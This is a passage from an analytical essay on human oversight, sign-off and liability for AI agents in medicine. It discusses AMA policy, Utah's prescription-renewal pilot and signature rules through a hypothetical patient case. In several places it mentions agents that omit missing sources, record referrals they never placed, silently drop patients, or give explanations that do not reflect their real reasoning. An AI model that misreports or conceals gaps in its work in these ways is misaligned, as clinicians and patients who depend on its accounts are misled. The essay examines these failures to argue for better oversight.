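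The comparison with a resident has limits, because a software update can change an agent's behavior overnight, while a resident who has learned to handle warfarin won't lose the skill that quickly. An agent's error can also recur in every hospital that uses it, rather than affecting only one resident's patients. After a major update, a hospital should therefore withdraw the agent's added authority until it has tested the agent again. The AMA's principle allows for this by listing a change in the technology as a reason to revisit authority and oversight.

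It is also unclear how much evidence is enough. Hospitals want software that saves time, so they may be tempted to require little evidence. Without agreed thresholds, two hospitals could give the same agent very different powers based on the same results.

### Whether the AMA's two texts conflict

For most current uses, the June policy and the October framework are compatible. The June policy puts the treating physician in charge, and the October framework helps determine how closely that physician, or someone else, must supervise each task. A hospital could follow both by letting an agent book appointments under a physician's standing instructions while requiring approval for changes to medicines.

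The October principle and the June policy differ when the evidence for an agent is very strong. Under the October principle, good enough evidence could justify an agent that acts without a treating physician's direction, which the June policy would still require however well the agent performed. Kallur's summary also refers to "human or institutional oversight", which might mean a hospital committee that audits results every month, whereas the June texts call for physicians.

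The texts also have different purposes. In June the delegates decided which laws the AMA should lobby for, while the October framework advises clinicians who are adopting agents now. The delegates left part of the question open by ordering a study of how regulators might license autonomous AI. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI", but refusing an agent a medical license doesn't determine which acts it may perform under someone else's license. So the texts don't contradict each other outright, but the AMA will have to choose between them if an agent ever proves safer without a physician's direction.

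### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI agent can renew prescriptions without a person approving each one. On January 6, 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, the company whose system is used in the pilot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections. According to TechTarget, the system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, and some cases go to a person automatically.

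Prescription renewals are a good candidate for letting an agent act without a physician approving each one. A clinician has already chosen the drug, the list of drugs is fixed, and each renewal runs out within three months. Delay is also dangerous, because a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets. If a physician has to approve every renewal, the patient may wait for an approval that is nearly always given, and the physician has less time for patients who need their attention.

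The results so far come from the supervised phase. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians therefore disagreed with about six or seven renewals per 100 requests (72 × 0.09 ≈ 6.5). Without their review, those renewals would have gone ahead. Some of the disagreements may have been matters of preference, so this isn't a rate of dangerous errors.

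Agreement is also a weak test of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and if they saw the recommendation before deciding, automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The state has started an independent review. Doctors were still reviewing renewals when Fierce Healthcare reported the results, so the pilot had not yet produced evidence about renewals without physician review.

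Reviewing 250 patients can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If reviewers found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, that would be fairly good evidence only that the overall rate is below about 1.2%. A rate of 1% would still mean 100 dangerous renewals in every 10,000, and the drugs and patients in the first 250 cases may not represent later ones. The state would need to keep sampling renewals after the supervised phase, especially for riskier drugs.

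Mrs. Dunn would be a hard case for a system like this. Suppose warfarin is on its list and she asks it to renew her prescription a month after leaving hospital. A licensed provider did prescribe the drug, so the request meets the basic rule. The system could discover the switch to apixaban from her answers to its questions or from a hospital record, if it has access to one. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the state should require access to the patient's health record. It weighs the benefits against the information that clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair because clinicians also renew many prescriptions without a complete record, but for a drug like warfarin, the missing information may be a reason to improve the human process as well.

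The pilot also shows that officials can decide where to put approval points without consulting people who have relevant expertise. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Its members license the doctors who would otherwise make these decisions, so they could have advised on which drugs to exclude and when to stop the pilot. Under the AMA's June policy, the planned autonomous phase would be unacceptable without a treating physician's direction, while under the AMA's October framework its acceptability would depend on results that Utah doesn't yet have.

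## Sign-off: what a signature asserts

Dr. Weiss's signature adopted Mrs. Dunn's whole discharge summary as correct and her own, but all that the family doctor could see was a name and a time. A signature can assert any of three things:

- Identity: Dr. Weiss, and nobody else, signed.
- Reading: she read the document before she signed it.
- Truth: she vouches for its contents.

If Dr. Weiss signed the summary without reading it, her signature is accurate only about who signed. Even if she read every line, she vouched for a follow-up plan that was wrong. A senior doctor who trusts her resident may also knowingly vouch for a summary she hasn't read.

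### What the rules require

Hospitals, drug trials and medical journals have separate rules, which demand different combinations of the three.

| Rule | Applies to | Identity | Reading | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's conditions for hospitals | Entries in hospital records | Yes | The signer must be able to read the entry | Yes |
| Medicare's payment reviews | Records that support a bill | Yes, where a law requires it or a reviewer doubts the record | Not spelled out for most signatures | Yes, for notes written by a scribe |
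| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records required by the US drug regulator | Yes | Depends on the stated meaning | Depends on the stated meaning |
| ICH E6(R3) | Clinical trials | Yes | Yes, at agreed milestones | Yes, for data from the investigator's site |
| ICMJE authorship criteria | Papers in medical journals | Yes | Yes | A promise to resolve questions |

In hospitals that take patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, the person responsible for a service must date, time and authenticate the entry about it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, says in *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009) that each author must also take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or their responsibility, and that it is accurate. A doctor may not authenticate an entry she can't review, such as one not yet typed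 up, and a hospital may not treat her silence as consent. But the guidance doesn't require proof that she read the entry.

The text is old but probably still current, since the long list of changes in CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) doesn't include it. The hospital also has its own duty. Physicians Practice's *Medical records and AI scribes* (2026) quotes the regulation's requirement that records be "accurately written".

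Medicare is less strict about signatures when it reviews a bill. Under CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a reviewer ignores a missing signature if no law requires one and nobody doubts the record. The manual defines a handwritten signature as a mark of "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", which are four different things. Its rule for notes written by scribes is more exact: the doctor's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care, and the scribe doesn't have to sign.

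In 2025 CMS applied the same idea to records transcribed by AI. A clinician must sign such a record to authenticate it, according to *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a notice from LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people.

A doctor who forgot to sign an entry in a medical record can send Medicare a separate statement. In CMS's sample wording, she attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge". Only the person who wrote the entry can make this statement. CGS Medicare (2025), a company that processes Medicare claims, tells doctors that once a reviewer has asked for the file, they should use the statement instead of signing the note. The statement can establish afterwards who wrote the entry, but it is poor evidence that she read the entry at the time.

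Part 11 covers electronic records that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require, including many trial records, so it doesn't govern an ordinary visit note. FDA (2024) requires each signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". eCFR's *Signature manifestations* had the same wording in June 2026.

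Stating a signature's meaning improves on a bare name, but "review" could describe a check of every number or a quick read. In BioPharm International's *Signatures*, a company asks for advice after an auditor objected that its documents listed the names and titles of up to ten reviewers without defining what each was responsible for reviewing. According to the reply, the regulations don't give much detail on this.

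Under ICH E6(R3), the current international guideline on good clinical practice (January 2025), the investigator, who runs a trial at one site, may delegate tasks but keeps ultimate responsibility for them. She must ensure that the data her site reports are accurate, and review and endorse them at milestones agreed with the sponsor. An older guideline, ICH E3, includes a sample signature page for the clinical study report. The signer confirms that she has read the report and that, to the best of her knowledge, it accurately describes the study's conduct and results.

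The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

1. A substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting its data.
2. Drafting the paper or revising it critically.
3. Approving the final version.
4. Agreeing to be accountable for the whole work, by making sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved.

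The committee excludes AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for the work, and it requires authors to disclose any use of them. Under the fourth condition, an author guarantees that someone will investigate and resolve a reader's questions about the numbers, but not that every number is right.

### California's exemption for messages that a clinician has read

Under some laws, reading a text has legal consequences even if no one signs it. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

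There is a reasonable case for this exemption. If every message carried a notice, patients would soon ignore the notices. A doctor who has read a reply and decided to send it has also adopted it as her own. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts.

A clinician can qualify for the exemption from California's AI notice requirement by reading a message without finding its mistakes. In Biro's experiment, most of the physicians did this with each faulty reply. If they had sent those replies to real patients in California, the patients could have received dangerous advice without being told that AI had drafted it. A notice would not have corrected the advice, but it might have led some patients to ask a follow-up question.

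### Four hard cases

If Dr. Weiss signs Mrs. Dunn's summary without reading it, she has still adopted it; otherwise a doctor could escape responsibility for a document by not looking at it. But she had no grounds for vouching for it. Some doctors used to disclose this by marking letters "dictated but not read". Castro (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI in clinical documentation*, arguing that clicking "sign" is not the same as authorship and that passive review is not the same as owning the reasoning. The hospital can still use Dr. Weiss's signature to identify whom to ask about the summary, but the signature gives the family doctor very little evidence that the summary is right.

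Signing fifty notes at once can be acceptable. A doctor might read and correct each note after the visit, then sign them all at the end of the day. Part 11 allows a series of signings in one session. The signer enters all her credentials for the first record and may use only one of them for each later record, but she still signs each record separately.

The trouble starts when she hasn't opened the notes beforehand. In Berg's *Using health AI in the exam room*, family physician Jennifer Bryan estimates that reviewing a day's notes may take 15 minutes. With fifty notes, that would be 18 seconds each. The AI summaries in the NYU study averaged 282 words, so at an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute:

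50 × 282 / 240 ≈ 59 minutes

Visit notes may be shorter, and a doctor can skim what she remembers. Even so, a hospital that finds fifty notes signed in the same minute should check when the doctor opened each one, because the signing times alone don't show whether she read the notes carefully and then signed them together or signed them without reading.

If an agent files an entry under a clinician's login, the signature doesn't even correctly identify who made the entry. It names a person who may not know the entry exists. CMS forbids passing an authentication code to "another individual", and Part 11 allows only a signature's genuine owner to use it. Both texts predate AI agents, but exempting agents on the grounds that software isn't an individual would defeat the purpose of the rules, which is to let a reader trust the name.

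Under the CMS guidance, a hospital must be able to show that the practitioner authenticated the entry after it was created, so the clinician's earlier instruction to file the note when the agent finished is not enough. It would be better to give the agent its own account, so that the record shows that the software drafted the note and the clinician signed it. This would also protect the clinician, since Part 11 requires companies to hold people accountable for actions initiated under their electronic signatures.

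The remaining case is a paper whose authors never saw the agent's intermediate analyses, such as the readmissions study in which the agent dropped patients without a follow-up visit. The authors can approve the final version because they have read it. But they can honestly promise to resolve questions about its accuracy only if they kept the records needed to do so. With the raw data, the code and the trace, they can find the missing patients when a reader asks. If they deleted the trace and kept only the cleaned data, they may be unable to fulfill that promise.

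ICMJE also expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for the other parts of the work. In an ordinary team, whoever did the statistics can answer for them. If the agent did them, that part of the paper has no responsible author until someone takes responsibility for it. The team should assign it to a person before submission, and that person should examine the analysis. People who only gave the agent a question and approved its paper may not meet the first condition, and the paper would then have no qualified author.

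### The dispute over an enzyme finding

An author list also tells readers whose work it was, and that can be as hard to establish as whether the work is right. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

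The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can help with a discovery that rests on years of other people's work. The disagreement is about how much credit the model and those people each deserve. ICMJE's exclusion of AI authors doesn't resolve it, since a model can contribute without being able to answer for the result. A dated trace that separated what the researchers entered from what the model produced would help. Even with a complete trace, people could disagree about whether the decisive step was the idea, the data or the analysis.

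### Whether a final signature can cover a multi-step process

The case against relying on a signature at the end runs as follows:

1. A person can vouch only for what she knows or could have found out.
2. A finished document doesn't show the steps that produced it.
3. So a person who sees only the document can't vouch for those steps.
4. Readers assume that her signature covers them.
5. So the signature covers less than readers assume.

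Burugupalli and colleagues give an example from drug development in which an agent ranks hospitals as possible trial sites. One component correctly extracts the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past enrollment, but the handoff between them leaves out each site's current capacity. The ranking is therefore misleading, and a manager who signs it sees only a list that looks sensible.

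Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve this, because experiments that Lotz and Wenzel cite show that a model's account of its reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how it produced an answer. Lotz and Wenzel also argue that only people able to check can bear responsibility, which is a stricter version of the first premise.

The argument is weaker for documents that someone can check without knowing the steps. Dr. Okoro didn't know how the system had arrived at warfarin, but she found the error by opening the prescription chart. If Dr. Weiss had compared the whole summary with the chart and the notes, she could have vouched for its contents regardless of how the software had produced it. She couldn't have checked the readmissions paper this way, because the same agent produced both the evidence and the conclusion.

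The fourth premise is a claim about readers, and there is little evidence for it. Castro asserts that patients assume their physician wrote their record, but he cites no survey. Mrs. Dunn's family doctor probably took the signature as a sign that somebody had checked her medicines, but a more cynical colleague might not have.

Medicare's sample attestation statement and the ICH E3 signature page both limit the signer's claim to the best of her knowledge. This is fair to a careful signer, who can't know everything, but it also suits a careless one, because the less she checks, the less likely she is to know of an error that would make her statement false.

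Defenders of the final signature reasonably reply that doctors have always signed for work they didn't do or watch. A senior doctor countersigns a resident's note without repeating the examination. A doctor who writes that a patient's potassium is normal hasn't tested the blood herself. If these signatures are acceptable, it is unclear why a signature on an agent's work should require more.

They are acceptable because the signer has reasons to trust the process that she can't see. ICH E6(R3) makes some of these reasons explicit. An investigator may delegate only to people or organizations with suitable qualifications, and her supervision should reflect the importance of the data and the risk to participants. Residents and laboratories meet such conditions in different ways, and agents meet them only in part:

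| Reason for trust | Resident | Laboratory | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has tested this kind of work | Exams and supervised cases | Reference samples with known values | Possible for a fixed task, much harder when each task is new |
| The signer can find out what happened | She can ask, and the resident may volunteer a doubt | Records of each test | From a good trace, if someone has time to read it |
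| Someone else answers for their own part | The resident signs the entry | The laboratory's director | Nobody, unless the hospital or the vendor agrees to |

A hospital could measure the error rate of a system with a fixed sequence of steps, like MedAgentBrief, on its own patients and tell doctors which errors to expect. A doctor who signed its summaries after checking the medicines herself would then be relying on it much as she relies on a laboratory for a blood test, though the system's error rate would be higher.

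Past performance is a weaker reason to sign off when an agent chooses its own sources and tools, because good results on last month's patients don't show which records it opened for this one. A resident who couldn't open the prescription chart would probably say so, but an agent may finish the summary from the admission notes without mentioning that the chart was missing.

So a final signature on an agent's work can still be useful, but it needs support from either a direct check of the contents or evidence about the process. Without either, it provides little more than a name to contact.

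### What a fuller attestation would record

A more informative attestation would record what someone checked, against what, and who did it. For Mrs. Dunn's summary, it might have looked like this:

| Part of the summary | What someone did | Compared with | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current blood thinner | Verified and corrected | Prescription chart, note from day four | Dr. Okoro |
| Other medicines | Read | Nothing | Dr. Marsh |
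| Follow-up plan | Read | Nothing | Dr. Marsh |
| Medicines stopped during the stay | No check | Nothing | Nobody |

Dr. Weiss would sign below the table, so she would be endorsing the summary subject to those limits. The family doctor would see that nobody had checked which medicines the hospital had stopped. He might then have phoned the ward before leaving warfarin on Mrs. Dunn's list.

Research papers can do this in a paragraph. Lotz and Wenzel describe how they used agents to search the literature for their article. The agents summarized papers and supplied quotations, while Lotz and Wenzel chose which papers to use and read every cited work themselves. They also checked each change that a language model had suggested to the text. They list the kinds of error they found, such as one-sided assessments of articles and wrong author names. A reader still has to trust their account, but knows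 what they claim to have done and could challenge it if a citation turned out to be wrong.

For agents, the attestation should also point to a record of the process. Burugupalli and colleagues want this record to show tool calls, approvals, and where a safety rule applied. They found that existing guidelines often mention audit trails but rarely define how to reconstruct an agent's intermediate behavior. A signer doesn't have to read the whole record; she could state, for example, that she looked at which sources the agent opened and that someone else tested the rest.

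An obvious objection is that if the attestation took a minute, it would use up about a third of the time Stanford's physicians appeared to save on each summary. Doctors may also hesitate to write "nobody checked this" in a document a lawyer could later read.

Software could quickly fill in part of the table, since it records which notes a doctor opened and when. But opening a chart isn't the same as comparing it with the draft. If the software inserted "verified against the chart" automatically, the attestation would be no better than a signature on an unread draft. The doctor should therefore enter the result of each check herself. To limit the time this takes, a hospital could require it only for the few items where an error is most likely to cause serious harm, such as blood thinners, allergies and medicines stopped during the stay.

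## Accountability: who answers when a signed document is wrong

If a lawyer finds a note on a discharge summary saying that nobody checked it, she will ask whose job it was to check. Being accountable for an error can mean having to explain it, correct it, face discipline or pay compensation. Different bodies enforce these consequences and apply different tests, so the person who has to explain an error is often not the one who pays compensation.

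### One wrong dose

Suppose the agent gets Mrs. Dunn's drug right this time but the dose wrong. Her prescription chart lists 5 mg of apixaban twice a day, the usual dose for her irregular heartbeat. The agent looks the drug up in a reference tool, finds the first-week dose for patients who already have a blood clot, and writes 10 mg twice a day. Dr. Weiss reads the summary, misses the error and signs. The family doctor prescribes 10 mg, and Mrs. Dunn bleeds.

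| Form of accountability | What someone has to show | Who could answer for the dose | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | A licensed person fell short of professional standards | Dr. Weiss, the family doctor | A warning, limits on practice, loss of the license |
| Malpractice | A clinician's carelessness harmed a patient | Dr. Weiss, the family doctor, often the hospital as employer | Compensation |
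| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | The vendor or manufacturer | Compensation |
| Institutional duty | The hospital chose, set up, staffed or monitored the system badly | The hospital | Compensation, action by regulators |
| Research misconduct | A researcher invented, falsified or copied material, and not by honest mistake | Nobody, unless the dose appears in research | Retraction, loss of funding |

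A medical board can discipline only the people it licenses, not the agent or the vendor. Under the AMA's position that AI can't hold a physician's license, the agent would remain outside the board's authority. A board would probably treat a habit of signing unread summaries more seriously than a single error such as a missed dose.

In a malpractice case, the main dispute would be whether a reasonable doctor in Dr. Weiss's position would have checked the dose. The family doctor could also be found negligent, because 10 mg twice a day is an odd long-term dose for someone without a clot, and he could have phoned the hospital.

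Product liability is harder to predict. In theory, Mrs. Dunn's lawyer would have to show that the software was defective, but not that the vendor was careless. The vendor would reply that every language model is sometimes wrong and that it had told hospitals to check the output. Her lawyer could answer that a simple program comparing the drafted dose with the chart would have caught the error, so leaving out that check was a design defect. US courts haven't settled whether software is a product at all. A 2024 EU directive counts software as a product, but it applies only to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

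Contracts can change who pays. Suppose a court awards Mrs. Dunn $1,000,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the vendor and 20% to Dr. Weiss. If the hospital has promised to cover the vendor's losses in an indemnification clause, the hospital pays $800,000 and the vendor pays nothing. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October 29 liability framework targets such clauses. The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and a contract could undo that division by shifting a developer's share to its customers.

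### The same error in a research paper

Suppose an agent writes up a trial and reports a dose of 10 mg when the patients took 5 mg. The authors approve the paper, and a doctor elsewhere follows it. US rules for federally funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and exclude honest error. An author who checked the dose against the trial protocol but misread the protocol has made an honest error. It is much less clear whether an author who never opened the protocol was reckless, and the answer may depend on what colleagues in the field normally check.

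A journal can correct or retract a paper without establishing what its authors intended, and arXiv's one-year ban also applies without proof of intent to deceive. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes a policy that *Health Affairs* issued in October 2026. The policy requires authors to review AI-assisted work, disclose all AI use and remain responsible for the content. The journal also advises them not to let AI manage their references.

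An honest team that disclosed its use of an AI agent could still publish a wrong dose, and software that detects AI-written papers can't find that error. Much of the worry about AI and misconduct, however, concerns fake papers. AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* quotes a report by an AMA council that describes an "arms race" between this detection software and the makers of AI writing software.

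A patient harmed by a research error also has less chance of compensation. The trial's authors never treated her, so she would have difficulty bringing a malpractice claim against them, and her own doctor could argue that relying on a published trial was reasonable.

### Why the signer is the usual choice

People who want to hold the signer responsible argue that patients need someone who will answer for errors. Mrs. Dunn's daughter can't question a model, and a vendor may send her to the hospital, which may send her back, but she can easily find a named doctor. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the AMA and the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society took a similar view in August 2026, describing physicians as ultimately responsible for decisions that fit a patient's goals and circumstances.

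The signer also had a chance to stop the error. Dr. Weiss had the draft in front of her and the right dose in the chart. The family doctor had a later chance and a pharmacist probably had another, so signing was not the last chance to prevent harm, though it is often described that way. A better argument for blaming Dr. Weiss is that she had the best chance, since she could open the hospital's chart and they might not have been able to.

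The remaining reason is deterrence. A doctor who could lose her license over an unread summary is more likely to read it. At an AMA panel, one speaker said, "Physicians engaging with AI should understand they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes." But Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that the same speaker also asked for mandatory transparency from developers, because physicians need to know what the tools can't do.

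The threat of liability prevents only errors that a careful person would notice. Physicians in Biro's experiment missed most of the planted errors, but no real patients were involved, so the experiment can't show how much that threat would have helped. It also matters who can prevent the error with the least effort. If a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and a doctor takes a minute to compare each one's blood thinner with the chart, the check takes about 333 hours a year. A program could make the comparison every time, but if only doctors are liable, neither the vendor nor the hospital has much financial reason to build one.

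Some people doubt that the signer should be there at all. A viewpoint in JAMA, as described by TechTarget, predicts that AI alone will provide better care in cognitive tasks than physicians, with or without AI. Two of its authors run a health AI company and a venture capital firm. If the prediction is right, a doctor who edits a draft might do more harm than good, and her chance to intervene would be a weak reason to blame her. Patients would still need someone to explain and pay for errors, though it might no longer be the doctor.

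### Blame without control

The opposing argument is that blame is fair only if a person could have known about the error and could have acted on it. A heavy workload can make both impossible. Suppose Dr. Weiss has an hour to sign 15 summaries, or four minutes each. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, she could check one or two claims in each summary.

That doesn't excuse her completely. If she can check only one or two claims, the dose of a blood thinner should be among them. It would be fair to criticize her for spending her four minutes on the wording, but much less fair to blame her for missing an error in the patient's family history.

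A clinician's employer decides how much time she has to check a note before signing it. HealthDay (2026) describes Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, who spends time correcting the notes his AI scribe writes. He fears that managers will count on the time savings and schedule more patients, leaving him with more notes to correct and less time for each. Kaiser's spokesman said that the company doesn't require its clinicians to use AI.

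In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to assign responsibility for a failure to a human who had little control over an automated system. This could happen to Dr. Weiss. Elish's term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the human operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

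One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light seemed to indicate that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The valve was stuck open. Much of the public account still stressed operator error. An agent's note can mislead a doctor in much the same way if it records a referral the agent never placed.

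Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. A doctor who edits drafts for years and then has to write a difficult summary alone might be in a similar position.

Dr. Weiss had more control than those operators. She had minutes instead of seconds, the correct dose was on the chart, and she could have refused to sign. Elish's concept implies only that blame can exceed control, so the human may still deserve some blame. The concept is a good reason to examine Dr. Weiss's working conditions before judging her, but it isn't a good reason to avoid judging her at all.

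Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and finds two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them. By assuming that they can, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

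Green writes about government, where an official might see a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime but can't look up the right answer. Dr. Weiss's oversight should be more effective because she can check the answer. But in the studies of review, physicians often left in errors they could have spotted from medical knowledge alone.

A more practical objection is that requiring proof could keep useful software out of hospitals, even though nobody asks a hospital to prove that its senior doctors catch residents' mistakes. But Green's standard isn't very hard to meet for documentation, since a hospital could test its doctors with planted errors and publish the results.

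The two arguments can both be right because they suit different forms of accountability. Dr. Weiss can reasonably be the one to explain the error to Mrs. Dunn, since explaining it requires little control over it. Any discipline of Dr. Weiss should depend on what she knew and had time to do. Compensation could come mostly from the hospital and the vendor, which can afford it and change the system. The AMA's October framework, as Kallur summarizes it, assigns accountability on a similar principle.

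### What clinicians expect

Clinicians seem to expect to take the blame. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. One of the five themes they identified was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". Participants were fairly willing to hand over scheduling, documentation and coordination, and more wary about tasks involving risk or clinical judgment. But they expected to remain responsible for whatever they handed over.

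A physician told the interviewer that if something went wrong, "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" Physicians talked mostly about answering for bad outcomes, while nurses talked more about having to notice and respond to an inappropriate action. For Mrs. Dunn, that responsibility could fall to the nurse who goes through her medicines with her before she leaves. Nurses don't sign the discharge summary, so people debating signatures can easily overlook them.

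Participants also expected checking to become a job in itself. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Mache and colleagues call supervising, correcting and handling exceptions "second-order workload". This matters for the argument from control, because a hospital that counts only the work an agent removes will leave no time for this extra work.

The interviews are better evidence of attitudes than of practice. Participants volunteered, received a briefing on agentic AI first, and mostly described what they expected from systems they didn't yet use. The participants may also be wrong about the law. But if clinicians already assume they will answer for everything, threatening them with more liability may not make them much more careful.

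### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, a jury may decide whether Dr. Weiss was careless, and experiments suggest that jurors take the AI's output into account. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a physician followed or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician more favorably for following the AI when it recommended standard care. Physicians who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

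*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. For a missed brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were about 79% and 64%. In the brain case, participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they also learned how often the software raised false alarms.

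Both experiments used written stories, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors, and neither involved a document drafted by AI. The closest parallel to the radiology study would be a checking program that flagged Mrs. Dunn's dose before Dr. Weiss signed. If Dr. Weiss ignored the flag, a jury would probably judge her more harshly than if the hospital had no such program. Hospitals would be wise to record how often their flags are wrong, so that a doctor who ignored one could explain why.

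No court or medical board appears to have published a decision on who is responsible for an error in an AI-drafted clinical note. The nearest case in the sources is a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the software developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A documentation vendor could try the same defense if its license required clinicians to review every draft.

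That defense may become less reliable. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He also pointed out that fault inside an opaque model is hard to prove. In Mrs. Dunn's case, a trace showing that the agent took the dose from the wrong reference page would greatly help her lawyer. Without one, the vendor could say that nobody knows where the 10 mg came from.

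### The AMA's November policy

On November 9, 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable instead of the physician. Participants in the radiology experiment were harder on a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI, which shows why physicians might want the first protection.

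Bettelheim describes further demands to protect physicians when a product injures someone despite being used as intended. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Organizations would be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product.

There is a good case for the last point because it puts responsibility on whoever removed the physician's choice. The insurance requirement is sensible too, because Mrs. Dunn would gain little from a judgment against a small company with no money. The AMA presented its October liability framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

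The phrase "as intended" could undo much of this protection. If the vendor's instructions tell the doctor to verify every dose before signing, and Dr. Weiss didn't, she wasn't using the product as intended. A vendor could exclude almost every missed error from the protection by writing instructions that no busy doctor could follow. Legislators could prevent this by asking whether the instructions were realistic for how the hospital used the product.

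The policy could also leave a patient without anyone to sue. Suppose Dr. Weiss followed reasonable instructions and missed the dose, and a court finds the software no worse than comparable products and therefore not defective. The policy would protect her, the vendor wouldn't be liable, and Mrs. Dunn would have to show that the hospital failed in its own duty. A fund that compensates patients without proof of fault would close this gap, but it would need funding.

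Bettelheim reports that hospitals also generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, since a hospital may be unable to find flaws in a "black box". That is reasonable for flaws in the model, but a vendor can't see that one ward has given its doctors four minutes per summary. AMA's *Implement health AI?* recommends making executives in the health system accountable for its AI, which at least puts the duty on people who control staffing and budgets.

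### The medical boards

On November 12, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released the proceedings of a joint forum. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) lists modernizing oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce among the subjects. The AMA's own page describes the proceedings as an examination of "physician responsibility and accountability for patient care". Such proceedings can set priorities, but they don't bind any state medical board.

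The federation has also started drafting its own recommendations. According to KFF, a work group met in Washington in early October to consider AI that performs clinical functions, such as diagnosis and prescribing, with little or no direct physician supervision. Its recommendations won't be binding either, though boards and legislators could build on them. The federation's leaders have argued that existing structures should govern AI and that physicians should remain accountable for their use of it.

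This is compatible with what the AMA wants, though it sounds like the opposite, if discipline and compensation are kept separate. A board could warn Dr. Weiss for signing summaries she hadn't read, while the hospital and the vendor compensated Mrs. Dunn. The positions would conflict only if the legal protection the AMA wants also covered discipline, or if courts treated a board's warning as proof that the doctor alone should pay.

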